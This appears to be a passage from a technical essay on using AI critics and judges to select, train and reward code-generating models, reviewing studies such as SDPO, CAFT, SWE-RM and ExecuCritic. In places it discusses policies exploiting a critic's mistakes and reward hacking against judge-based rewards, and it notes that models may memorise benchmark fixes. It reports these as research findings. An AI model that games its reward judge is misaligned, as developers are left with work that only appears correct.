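There is moderate evidence that written reasons make a critic's scores more accurate. Nebius' reasoning critics chose better than its single-pass critic on a small sample, but the two started from different models. OpenHands' 24 features added 10.2 points in the pooled test, but the choice between Sonnet and Opus may have mattered a lot there. The checklist beat direct judgement by 3.5 and 4.0 points, and access to the repository is a fairly clear explanation.

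Reasons also help people see which failed requirement kept the system from choosing a patch, or notice that the requirement itself is wrong. A critic that selects well among ten attempts may not make a good training reward, because training against a critic is much more likely to exploit its mistakes.

### When the tests are wrong

All these comparisons on SWE-bench Verified rely on the benchmark's tests to determine whether a patch is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 issues, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each issue, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

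In 35.5% of the audited issues, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one issue was a request for Python type hints to appear in diagrams produced by the code-checking tool pylint. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct solution with a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. Another 5.1% had other problems.

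The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately looked at hard cases. But the 82 flawed issues alone are 16% of the 500, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. METR's maintainers found a valid patch rejected by the tests in only one of 27 issues, but those issues came from three projects and weren't selected for difficulty.

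Flawed tests can make a good critic look bad. Suppose five patches correctly fix a pylint issue, but the tests require the name `get_annotation` and only one patch happens to use it. The issue then counts as having mixed outcomes, and a critic that picks any of the other four patches is marked wrong. Some of the gap between today's critics and a perfect selector may come from cases like this.

A critic can seem better than it is if its model has memorised fixes for the issues used to test it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or other specific details for some issues. Such a model could write a checklist that favours patches similar to the original fix, and so do better on old public issues than on new private ones.

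Some patches also pass the tests when they should fail. Raghavendra and colleagues asked GPT-5 to examine patches that had passed the tests but scored low on the checklist. It classified 54% of the failed requirements as useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case, and the other 46% as redundant, too specific or mistaken. Since GPT-5 had also graded the patches, a human needs to check these percentages.

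Gerek and colleagues found errors in both the tests and the judge's assessments, such as tests that didn't match the task and defects that the judge missed when reading a patch but that stopped the code from running. Tests and checklists fail in different ways, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that a simple combination of checklist scores and generated tests could select better than either alone.

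## Training a model on criticised and revised work so that it no longer needs the critic

Training a policy on criticised and revised work can make the critic's improvements last. Using the critic only to pick the best of eight attempts leaves the policy unchanged, so the next task needs eight more attempts and the critic again.

### Criticise, revise, test and fine-tune

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) describe a simple recipe in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*:

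1. A model writes a program that fails its tests.
2. A person explains in words what is wrong with it.
3. A model revises the program using the comment, and the researchers keep the revision only if it passes the tests.
4. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the original model to write the revised program when it sees only the task.

This raised a 6-billion-parameter model's success rate on basic Python problems by 10 percentage points, a relative gain of 38%, which implies a starting rate of about 26%. In the CTRL experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 78% of a similar set before any critique, so the 2023 figures are mainly of historical interest. Most later projects replaced the human comments with execution output or comments from a language model, which cost much less to collect.

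The training example for /safedir would contain the task and a program that resolves links and uses commonpath. The policy would not see the startswith() version or the comment explaining why that version is unsafe.

Song and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the whole loop of attempt, critique and revision. They found that the policy became better at revising but hardly better at its first attempt, which is all that matters once the critic is gone.

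### Learning from revisions and predicting critiques

Song and colleagues developed two methods that use critiques during training to improve a model's first attempt. A judge wrote the critiques, and the tasks were logic puzzles, competition maths and creative writing.

In the method they call self-distillation, the policy answers, reads a critique and revises. The algorithm then treats the revision as an answer to the original prompt, without the critique, and makes it more or less likely according to

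advantage = reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose one of four first attempts is correct and, after the critiques, all four revisions are correct. Ordinary GRPO would compare the revisions only with each other, and the policy would learn nothing because all four have the same reward. With the first attempts' average reward of 0.25 as the baseline, each correct revision has an advantage of +0.75. A failed revision would have an advantage of −0.25, so the policy also learns from failures, which the 2023 recipe discards. As the first attempts improve, the baseline rises and the updates shrink.

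The policy wrote each revision with the critique in its prompt, but it is trained to produce that revision without the critique. An exact correction would weight each revision by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token. If each token of a 200-token program is 2% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.98^200, or about 0.02. If each is 2% more likely, the weight is about 52. A few revisions would then dominate training. Song and colleagues left the weights out, which biases the updates somewhat, but training was more stable and the final results were better.

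Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the critique of its own attempt. A critique of a failed attempt may contain a hundred tokens, and the policy can learn from each one. A policy trained this way can also write its own critiques after deployment and use them to revise its work.

Both methods beat ordinary GRPO on all three kinds of task. Fine-tuning only on correct revisions did worse than the methods that use a baseline. The experiments didn't include programming, where tests can check the revisions more reliably than a judge can check a story.

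### SDPO: the same model scores its first attempt again

Writing a revision takes about as much computation as writing the first attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid this step with a method called self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO. The policy acts as its own teacher:

1. The policy answers a question.
2. The system obtains feedback on the answer, such as an error message.
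3. The same model receives the question and the feedback. It goes through the original answer and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token.
4. Training moves the policy's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

In the paper's example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The policy writes:

```python
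def numbers_up_to_n(n):
    return list(range(1, n + 1))
```

The feedback is "Don't include n." A correct answer would now end the range at n, so the plus sign is where the program goes wrong. Suppose that the policy gave the plus sign a probability of 0.6 before the feedback and 0.15 after it. The advantage of a token is the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

ln(0.15 / 0.6) = −1.39

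The table adds some other tokens, again with invented probabilities.

| Token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| `+` after `n` | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 |
| `)` after `n`, which the policy didn't write | 0.35 | 0.80 | +0.83 |
| `1` after `+` | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

Training makes the plus sign less likely and the closing bracket more likely, but doesn't change the probability of `return`. The `1` has an advantage near zero because it is still the obvious next token after the plus sign.

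GRPO would instead give every token in this failed attempt, including `return`, the same advantage. That advantage would be −0.58 if one attempt in a group of four had passed and zero if all four had failed. SDPO can still learn from a group with no successes if the model can interpret the feedback. The extra computing time is small because scoring existing tokens is much faster than generating new ones.

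Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, probably because larger models interpret feedback better.

The feedback in this experiment was mainly execution output, such as an error message with the input that caused it. If another attempt at the same problem had passed, the model saw that solution instead. The result shows that a policy can turn text into useful corrections for individual tokens. However, the experiment used no AI critic, and a critique is more likely to be false than an error message, which is almost always true.

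### A smaller gain in a second laboratory

Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, ran the same comparison and found a much smaller difference:

| Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6 | Hübotter and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% | 45.6% |
| SDPO | 48.8% | 47.3% |
| SDPO's lead, in points | 7.6 | 1.7 |

Most of the discrepancy comes from GRPO, which scored 4.4 points higher in the second study, while SDPO scored only 1.5 points lower. SDPO therefore seems to work on these problems, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the baseline.

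Li and colleagues argue that SDPO is limited because nobody trains the teacher to use feedback. As the policy improves, reading the feedback changes its probabilities less, and the teacher becomes worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. Their method, VPD, alternates between two updates. The first trains the model, with the feedback in its prompt, to favour successful attempts over failed ones. The second trains the policy to match this improved teacher without seeing the feedback. VPD scored 49.6% on LiveCodeBench, and training took 30% to 55% longer than with SDPO.

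The study also includes AI-written feedback, though for science questions rather than code. The model criticised its own failed attempts, and these critiques served as the feedback:

| Method and feedback | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no written feedback | 69.8% | 73.1% |
| SDPO, a successful attempt | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| SDPO, self-critique | 67.5% | 74.9% |
| VPD, a successful attempt | 74.3% | 77.2% |
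| VPD, self-critique | 72.0% | 78.1% |

Self-critiques were about as useful as correct solutions, so they may help with problems that the policy never solves. But SDPO did worse than GRPO with the smaller model, whichever feedback it used. The model criticised attempts that had already failed, so it had little opportunity to call correct answers wrong.

SDPO's performance collapsed in two other settings: training on hard maths problems and training base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. VPD delayed the collapse, but GRPO did better in both settings. Li and colleagues suggest that a base model can't interpret the feedback, and that in maths an imprecise teacher may reinforce wrong steps. They didn't test either explanation directly.

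### KernelBench: no benefit from feedback

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) applied SDPO to GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The benchmark, KernelBench, checks whether a kernel gives the right result and compares its speed with a reference version's. Barnes briefly trained GPT-OSS-120B, a 120-billion-parameter model, on the test tasks themselves and measured the share of its kernels that were both correct and faster than the reference.

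The share was 26.3% when the teacher received execution feedback and 30.4% when it didn't. It was lower with feedback in all three runs, by 3 to 5 points. The feedback was quite detailed, covering compilation, correctness, running time and error messages.

Barnes suggests that written feedback is redundant when every program already has a precise speed measurement, and that a model this large may be able to interpret the errors without help. Unsuitable training could also explain the result. About 40% of the model's kernels met the same standard before any training on the test tasks, so both versions of SDPO ended below the starting point. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether feedback helps when training is working.

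The test also covered only five tasks, and the results varied much more between runs than between the two methods. Barnes' teacher prompt included the outcome of running an attempt but not the attempt's code. That omission is unlikely to explain the contrast with LiveCodeBench, because Hübotter and colleagues' published prompt template doesn't repeat the code either.

KernelBench is a reason to include a version without feedback in every such experiment, because a gain from self-distillation can otherwise look like a gain from the feedback.

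### Teaching agents to explain their mistakes

An agent can also learn from critiques of individual steps. Usually, a stronger model supplies the action the agent should have taken, and the agent is trained to take it. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the agent would learn more from an explanation of the mistake.

Suppose an airline's customer-service agent cancels a booking without checking whether the fare allows it. The corrected action is to look up the fare conditions. The critique adds the reason, which is that company policy requires this check before any cancellation. The agent could apply that rule to bookings that look quite different.

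The CAFT method leaves the mistaken action in the agent's record and adds a message that the action was wrong. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the agent to write the critique and then the corrected action. The agent also trains on the steps it got right, but with a lower weight. After training, it runs normally, without being asked for critiques.

Zeng and colleagues tested four small and medium-sized models on customer service and a simulated online shop, which makes eight settings. The averages below are calculated from their results for each setting.

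| What the agent learned from its mistakes | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original agent) | 42.8% |
| The corrected action, with the mistake removed from the record | 51.2% |
| The corrected action, with the mistake left in | 52.5% |
| The critique | 57.4% |
| The critique and the corrected action | 59.5% |

Training on the critique alone beat training on the corrected action alone in every setting, even though the agent was never shown the corrected action separately. The full method beat ordinary training on corrected actions by an average of 8.4 points, but a large part of that gain came from one model in the online shop, which scored 31.6% with corrected actions and 58.9% with the full method. Without that result, the average lead is 5.6 points.

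Zeng and colleagues gave the critic, Gemma 4 31B, information that the agent didn't have, including the correct actions and the criteria for success. When they removed this information, success in customer service fell by an average of 7.5 points across three agents. Two of the three then did worse than agents trained on corrected actions from the fully informed critic. Giving the critic more detailed instructions mattered less than giving it the answers.

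Gemma 4 31B also improved when it criticised its own attempts, by 4.3 points in customer service and 7.9 in the shop. This is useful for developers who have no stronger model to use as a critic, but the model again had the answers while writing the critiques. In customer service, the same model also played the customer and judged part of the outcome, so an agent trained on its critiques may have benefited from adapting to that particular model. Critiques also helped in the shop, which checks purchases against fixed requirements.

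Training the smaller agents to copy the stronger model's complete attempts was less reliable than CAFT. In customer service, it worked slightly better than CAFT for two of the three agents. In the shop, the agents' success rates fell to between 15% and 19%, below where they had started. They learned to keep searching for products, as the stronger model did, but not when to stop and buy one, whereas critiques of their own attempts addressed the mistakes they made.

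### Critique-Coder: learning to judge code

In CAFT, the agent imitates another model's critiques, whereas *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy to write its own. The policy reads a problem and another model's solution, writes a critique and ends with a verdict of True or False. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the test results and 0 otherwise. Training uses GRPO and mixes these critique tasks with ordinary programming tasks, where the reward is the share of tests that the policy's code passes.

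The study varied the proportion of critique exercises while keeping the total amount of training data the same. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged across five coding scores:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 44.8 |
| Programming only | 45.7 |
| 80% programming, 20% critique | 47.2 |
| 50% programming, 50% critique | 46.2 |
| Critique only | 44.5 |

Adding a small amount of critique training helped, but critique training alone left the model slightly worse than before. The clearest loss was on a set of hard programming tasks, where the model scored 17.6 after critique training alone and 23.0 after either programming training alone or the 20% mix. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the policy adapted to judging solutions and became worse at producing them.

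The 1.5-point gain over programming alone may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used one of the five scores, LiveCodeBench v5, to choose which version of each model to keep. Without that score, the gain is about 1.2 points. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, gained 1.7 points, so the benefit looks real but modest.

The trained policy was still poor at choosing among its own solutions. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten solutions to each problem, judge each one 64 times and keep the one with the most True verdicts. This didn't improve the score. So critique training seems to have changed how the policy thinks while it writes, without making it a reliable reviewer of finished code. One sign of this change is that it reasoned for longer before each answer.

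The verdict labels also contained mistakes. To avoid rejecting correct programs that ran out of time, Ruan and colleagues labelled a solution True if it passed more than 80% of its tests. A program that failed three of 24 tests would therefore count as correct, and a critique that identified its bug and answered False would receive no reward.

### A judge that filters the agent's steps

A critic can improve training data by filtering it, without writing any of it. The usual filter for coding agents keeps every attempt that passes the tests, including those in which the agent tried to open files that don't exist or repeated the same search five times. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) used a judge to filter out such habits.

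At each step, the agent proposes three or five actions. The judge scores them on four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, using earlier findings to plan ahead, and avoiding errors. The agent then carries out the highest-scoring action. If the finished patch passes the tests, the whole attempt enters the training data. In another version, the agent carries out stretches of five or seven steps before the judge compares them.

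The researchers fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 attempts collected in each way, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None of these attempts | 28.0% |
| Attempts that passed the tests | 36.6% |
| The same, with the judge choosing from three actions | 39.3% |
| The same, with the judge choosing from five actions | 42.6% |
| The same, with the judge comparing stretches of steps | 40.2–40.5% |

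Every filter that used the judge did better than the test filter alone. The trained agents also made fewer avoidable errors and usually finished in fewer steps, which the tests alone couldn't have encouraged. Choosing among five actions takes more computation than collecting ordinary attempts, and the table doesn't show whether the judge was worth the extra computation.

The judge's input included the correct patch, which identifies the file the agent ought to open. This makes the judge's choices more accurate, but it restricts the method to tasks that someone has already solved. The judge may also favour lucky guesses, picking an action because it leads to the right file, and the agent may then learn to jump to a file without first finding evidence for it.

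The judge can be worse at programming than the agent. In another experiment, the agent resolved 48.0% of issues before this training and the judge resolved 43%. Training on attempts that passed the tests lowered the agent's score to 46.8%, while adding the judge raised it to 50.6%. The differences are small, and the judge again had the correct patch to compare against.

### How a false critique enters the weights

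In training, a false critique can affect every later answer, and the way this happens depends on the method.

Training on revisions passes on the consequences of the critique. A policy that believed CriticGPT's complaint about the lack of write access in the /safedir function might revise the first line to

```python
def open_safe(path, mode="r"):
```

and pass the mode on to open(). Every test that reads a file would still pass, because the default is unchanged. The revision would enter the training data, and the policy would learn to add write access to a function whose purpose is to restrict access.

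Tests do stop many worse revisions, such as those that break working code. How clean the remaining data is depends on the quality of the tests and on how often the revisions are right. In these invented cases, every correct revision passes the tests:

| Correct revisions | Wrong revisions that pass the tests | Share of the kept revisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 47% |
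| 10% | 1% | 8% |

Tests that work well on easy problems can let through a lot of bad data on hard ones, where developers most want help from a critic.

SDPO has no revision to test. If the task in the earlier example really did want n included, then "Don't include n" would be a false critique of a correct program. The plus sign would still get an advantage of −1.39, because the advantage depends on how far the feedback shifts the model's probabilities and not on whether the feedback is true. Hübotter and colleagues' setup prevents this error when the tests are reliable, because it gives the model any passing attempt as the correct solution, with no criticism of it. If an attempt fails, a critique that blames the wrong line would still make the policy less likely to write a correct line. VPD adds some protection by training the teacher on which attempts succeeded.

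Feedback modelling and CAFT train the policy to write critiques, so any flaw the critic hallucinates becomes part of the target text. CAFT's main safeguard is to give the critic the correct answers before it writes the critique, but it doesn't check afterwards whether the explanation is true. Critique-Coder checks only the verdict, so a critique with invented reasons can earn the full reward, as it could for DeepSeekMath-V2's proof grader.

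COBALT mixed in bad feedback and rewarded the policy for not following it. This can make a policy less likely to follow false critiques, but it doesn't remove them from the data.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) limits the critic's influence by filtering revisions. Its method, GOLF, shows the policy several of its failed attempts at a problem, together with critiques of them, and asks for new answers. If all the original attempts failed, the policy would learn nothing from the group, so GOLF replaces one of them with a successful revision. In a group of eight, this raises the average reward from 0 to 0.125. Before any division by the standard deviation, the revision then has an advantage of +0.875 and each failed attempt has −0.125.

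A false critique that leads to a failed revision never reaches this group, and when the policy can already solve the problem, GOLF leaves the group as it is. (The policy also practises revising, with a separate reward for each revision, so failed revisions do count there.)

This protection is only as reliable as the test of success. For programming, GOLF can check revisions by running them. In its experiments on chat and creative writing, the same model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques and assigned the rewards. If that model wrongly identifies a flaw, it will probably score the revision that "fixes" it higher, and the filter will keep the mistake.

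## SWE-RM and ExecuCritic: using a critic's verdict as a training reward

A critic that is good at picking the best of several attempts can still be a bad source of reward. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained two judges that read a coding agent's attempt at a software issue and returned a score between 0 and 1, with no written reasons. Choosing attempts by score raised the success rate by 4.7 points with judge A and 4.5 points with judge B. In reinforcement learning with these scores as rewards, the policy trained with judge A improved steadily, but training with judge B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

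### Four attempts with the same winner

Best-of-n selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, while reinforcement learning uses every score. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a task and only the first is correct. The table shows the scores that two invented judges give these attempts and the resulting GRPO advantages.

| Attempt | Strict judge | Advantage | Lenient judge | Advantage |
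|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0.9 | +1.73 | 0.9 | +0.73 |
| 2, wrong | 0.1 | −0.58 | 0.85 | +0.57 |
| 3, wrong | 0.1 | −0.58 | 0.1 | −1.72 |
| 4, wrong | 0.1 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.42 |

Both judges select attempt 1, which is correct. But training on the lenient judge's scores also makes attempts 2 and 4 more likely, and together they get more credit than attempt 1.

### Classification accuracy and calibration

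Shum and colleagues identify two properties that selection doesn't measure. One is classification accuracy, or how well the scores separate correct attempts from wrong ones across all tasks. They measure it with AUC, the ranking measure from the OpenHands study. Judge A's AUC was 0.095 higher than judge B's.

The other is calibration. If a judge is well calibrated, about 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are correct. To measure this, Shum and colleagues sort the attempts into ten bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct attempts, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Judge B's calibration error was three times judge A's.

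Ranking attempts correctly isn't enough. The lenient judge ranks the correct attempt above all three wrong ones, so its AUC within this group is perfect, but it does harm by scoring two of the wrong attempts at 0.85 and 0.8.

However, some calibration errors make no difference to GRPO, because it standardises the scores within each group. If the strict judge halved all its scores, to 0.45 and 0.05, the advantages would stay the same. A perfectly calibrated judge can also give no training signal. If it gave all four attempts 0.25, the true success rate, every advantage would be zero. This is a counterexample to a result derived in the SWE-RM paper, that rewards from a calibrated judge produce the same average update as the true outcomes.

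*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a milder version of this in agents trained to state how likely they were to succeed. Their average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while the success rate was 0.057. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare, so the study also had to measure whether the agents could tell good steps from bad ones.

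The comparison of judges A and B doesn't separate the effects of accuracy and calibration, since B was worse at both. Both judges trained on 20,000 attempts, but A's came from several policies and datasets, with two successes for every failure. B's came from one outside policy and one dataset, with four failures for every success. The experiment still shows that you can't predict from a judge's selection score whether the judge will work as a reward.

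### Building SWE-RM

For the final judge, SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that uses 3 billion of its parameters at a time. They collected more than 400,000 attempts by three policies and kept about 100,000, which they labelled by running each task's tests. The judge reads the whole record of an attempt and the final patch, and learns to answer YES or NO. Its score is

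score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

The ratio of successes to failures in the training data affected calibration much more than selection. When the ratio changed from two successes per failure to eight failures per success, the calibration error on one policy's attempts rose from 0.121 to 0.541, but the share of issues solved by selecting among 32 attempts fell only from 71.0% to 70.6%.

The judge also had to be able to read long attempts. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, which earlier judges had used, it could score only 12.5% of attempts. SWE-RM's limit is 256,000 tokens, which is enough to score all of them.

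SWE-RM doesn't write a critique, so a developer can't check why it rejected a patch. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a YES or NO verdict, but the judge's reward still depends only on whether that verdict matches the test results.

### SWE-RM as a reward, alone and with tests

Shum and colleagues trained a coding agent with several rewards. The best one added SWE-RM's score to the test result:

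| Outcome of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Resolves the issue | 1 + score |
| Finishes without resolving it | score |
| Doesn't finish | score − 0.5 |

The agent made 16 attempts at each issue. The training algorithm, GSPO, is related to GRPO and calculates advantages in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent resolved 54.8% of issues after training with the combined reward and 51.8% after training with tests alone, a difference of 15 issues. When trained with SWE-RM alone, the agent improved faster at first but ended up weaker.

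On four other benchmarks, SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated judge alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

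Shum and colleagues report that the poorly calibrated judge was about as good at selection as the judge it replaced, but it had been trained on only 5,000 attempts and also had a lower AUC. These results are strong evidence that a bad judge does harm, but again not that poor calibration is the reason.

### ExecuCritic: trusting the critic when it agrees with the tests

SWE-RM adds the judge's score to the reward whether or not the judge is reliable on the task at hand. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, adjust the critic's influence for each problem and train the critic alongside the policy:

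1. The policy writes eight programs for a problem.
2. The system runs the tests and records whether each program passed and, if not, how it failed, for example with a timeout.
3. The critic reads each program, writes a short critique and estimates the chance that the program passes.
4. The critic trains on the results. It learns to predict the verdict, to score passing programs well above failing ones, and to name the type of failure.
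5. The policy trains on the same eight programs, with an advantage that combines the tests and the critic.

The combined advantage is

test advantage + 0.5 × agreement × critic advantage

The critic advantage is the result of applying the GRPO formula to the critic's scores. Agreement, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the rank correlation between those scores and the test results within the group. For the four attempts scored by the lenient judge, agreement is about 0.77. The table compares the advantages under four kinds of reward.

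| Attempt | Judge alone | Tests alone | SWE-RM's sum | ExecuCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | +0.73 | +1.73 | +1.54 | +2.01 |
| 2, wrong | +0.57 | −0.58 | −0.10 | −0.36 |
| 3, wrong | −1.72 | −0.58 | −1.26 | −1.24 |
| 4, wrong | +0.42 | −0.58 | −0.18 | −0.41 |

Both ways of adding tests stop the policy from learning attempts 2 and 4. The critic still affects how strongly training discourages each wrong attempt.

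If the critic's ranking is unrelated to the test results, agreement is near zero and the critic has little effect. If the critic ranks the programs backwards, agreement is negative, which reverses the critic's scores so that they agree with the tests.

When all eight programs fail, the test results don't vary, so the formula can't correlate them with the critic's scores. Cao and He don't give a rule for this case. If agreement counts as zero, the policy learns nothing from the group, just as with ordinary GRPO. The safeguard may therefore keep the critic's scores from contributing to training on the hardest problems.

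Cao and He also present the method as a way to identify which part of a program caused it to fail, such as a missing import. Like GRPO, though, the method gives each program a single advantage, so the critic can distinguish between failed programs but can't direct the update to the faulty line.

### ExecuCritic's gains and savings

The main experiments use Qwen3-8B. The table gives the average score on six programming benchmarks and the share of issues resolved on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues.

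| Version | Six benchmarks | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 44.9% | 14.6% |
| ExecuCritic | 48.3% | 18.3% |
| Critic has no influence on the policy's training | 45.2% | 15.0% |
| Agreement always set to 1 | 46.0% | 15.8% |
| Critic trained first, then the policy | 46.2% | 15.9% |
| Judge that gives a score but no diagnosis | 46.5% | 16.0% |
| One round of attempts after training instead of three | 46.9% | 16.8% |

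Trusting the critic on every problem lost about two-thirds of the gain. Training the critic before the policy did about as badly.

The policy reached plain GRPO's final accuracy after about 240 of 400 training steps, with half as many attempts per problem. The critic also saves test runs after training by ranking the candidate programs so that the system tests only the top three. If all three fail, the policy reads the critique of the most promising one and tries again. On repository tasks, this lowered test runs per solved issue from 18.6 to 10.7.

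Some details of the evaluation are unclear. Cao and He say the benchmark scores come from one attempt per problem, but a table of test budgets gives the same 48.3% for eight test runs per problem. They also don't identify the tests the system ran between rounds. If these were the benchmark's hidden tests, the system could stop as soon as it had the right answer, which is the flaw Huang, Chen and colleagues found in early studies of self-correction.

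The figures for the critic's accuracy are also inconsistent. Cao and He report an AUC of 0.728 and a rank correlation of 0.71 with the test results. For pass-or-fail outcomes, an AUC of 0.728 allows a rank correlation of at most about 0.39, so the two numbers must come from different data or definitions. I would want another team to reproduce the gains before relying on their size.

### What a critic adds when tests already decide

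Alongside tests, a critic mainly helps by distinguishing between attempts that have the same test result. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this. After each group of attempts at a software issue, the policy itself compares pairs of attempts that both passed or both failed. For failures, it looks for progress, such as searching the right part of the repository or making a plausible edit. The comparisons raise or lower the reward by at most 0.15, so a failed attempt can never earn as much as a successful one.

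Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and measured the share of SWE-bench Verified issues it resolved:

| Reward | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 31.0% |
| Tests and random bonuses of the same size | 30.9% |
| Tests and comparisons of successful attempts | 32.0% |
| Tests and comparisons of failed attempts | 33.2% |
| Tests and both kinds of comparison | 33.1% |

The random bonuses didn't help, so the benefit came from the rankings and not just from varied rewards. Nearly all of it came from ranking failed attempts. Qwen3-32B improved less, from 34.4% to 35.5%.

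The policy saw a correct patch while making the comparisons, though not while attempting the task. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise progress on an unsolved problem.

The cap of 0.15 also does not limit the bonuses' effect when every attempt in a group fails. GRPO then divides the small bonuses by their equally small standard deviation, which turns them into full-sized advantages. Wu and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the bonuses small by only subtracting the average reward of the other attempts.

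This matters because the tests are also least trustworthy in groups with no successes. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used a judge to check whether each training task's tests matched its description. Tasks that the policy never solved were much more likely to be faulty than those it often solved. A critic could reward a correct attempt that a bad test had rejected, or remove the task from the training data, as the Qwen Team did. After this filtering, the policy did better on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third.

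### Training without tests

Tests supplied the labels for SWE-RM's 100,000 training examples, so its results don't show that a judge can replace tests. The judge applies what it learned from those labels to new attempts. For tasks such as improving documentation, where no test defines success, there may be no labels to train a judge on. Cao and He list this as a limitation of ExecuCritic, which needs tests for every training problem.

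*CodeScaler* (2026) reports that policies trained with its judge consistently beat those trained with tests, though it notes that earlier attempts to train with judges were unstable and prone to reward hacking. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on execution wherever that takes little time or compute, and otherwise checking that the substitute reward correlates with success on the real task.

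Another option is to write the missing tests. *ExecCritic* (2026), which is unrelated to ExecuCritic despite the similar name, trains one agent to write tests for an issue and another to repair the code using the results. Training raised the test-writing agent's success rate from 22.2% to 62.2%. Together, the two trained agents reached a success rate of 72.6%, 11.4 points above the original agent working without tests. Like a judge's verdict, a written test can be wrong, but a developer can read the test and rerun it.

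### Bi-NAC: training the critic for what the policy can use

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan et al., 2026) argues that a critic trained separately from the policy can give feedback that is correct but ineffective. For example, "use dynamic programming" may be the right advice for a slow program, but it won't help a small model that can't write the faster version.

Bi-NAC trains the policy and the critic in the same loop. The policy answers, the critic comments, the policy revises, and both earn a reward of 1 if the revision is correct. CTRL rewarded its critic in a similar way but didn't train its policy. In Bi-NAC, the critic should ideally account for how the policy will change in response to its feedback. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's best response into account.

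The critic's update gives each kind of critique credit equal to

(1 + λ) × success rate of the current policy − λ × success rate of a reference policy

where both policies revise their answers using the critic's feedback, and λ sets the weight of the reference. In theory, the reference is a policy that has fully adapted to this critic. The actual algorithm uses a recent checkpoint of the policy instead.

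If λ is 1, a kind of critique that leads both policies to a correct revision 60% of the time gets a credit of 0.6, while one that works 60% of the time for the current policy and 80% for the reference gets 0.4. So the update favours feedback that the current policy can already use about as well as the reference. Because the update doesn't simulate future training, the description of a critic trained for the policy's later learning fits the theory better than it fits the algorithm.

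These results are for a 1-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. The first-attempt figures are the final accuracy minus the reported improvement.

| What the researchers trained | First attempt | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 25.8% | 35.4% |
| The critic only | 29.2% | 38.0% |
| The policy only, with a generic instruction as feedback | 32.2% | 39.6% |
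| Both, without the reference term | 32.2% | 41.8% |
| Both, with the reference term (Bi-NAC) | 35.2% | 46.6% |

Training both models worked better than training either one alone, and the reference term added 4.8 points. But ordinary GRPO reached 36.6% with a single attempt, so Bi-NAC's policy without its critic was no better than GRPO's. Bi-NAC's advantage comes from the second attempt, as in the experiment by Song and colleagues.

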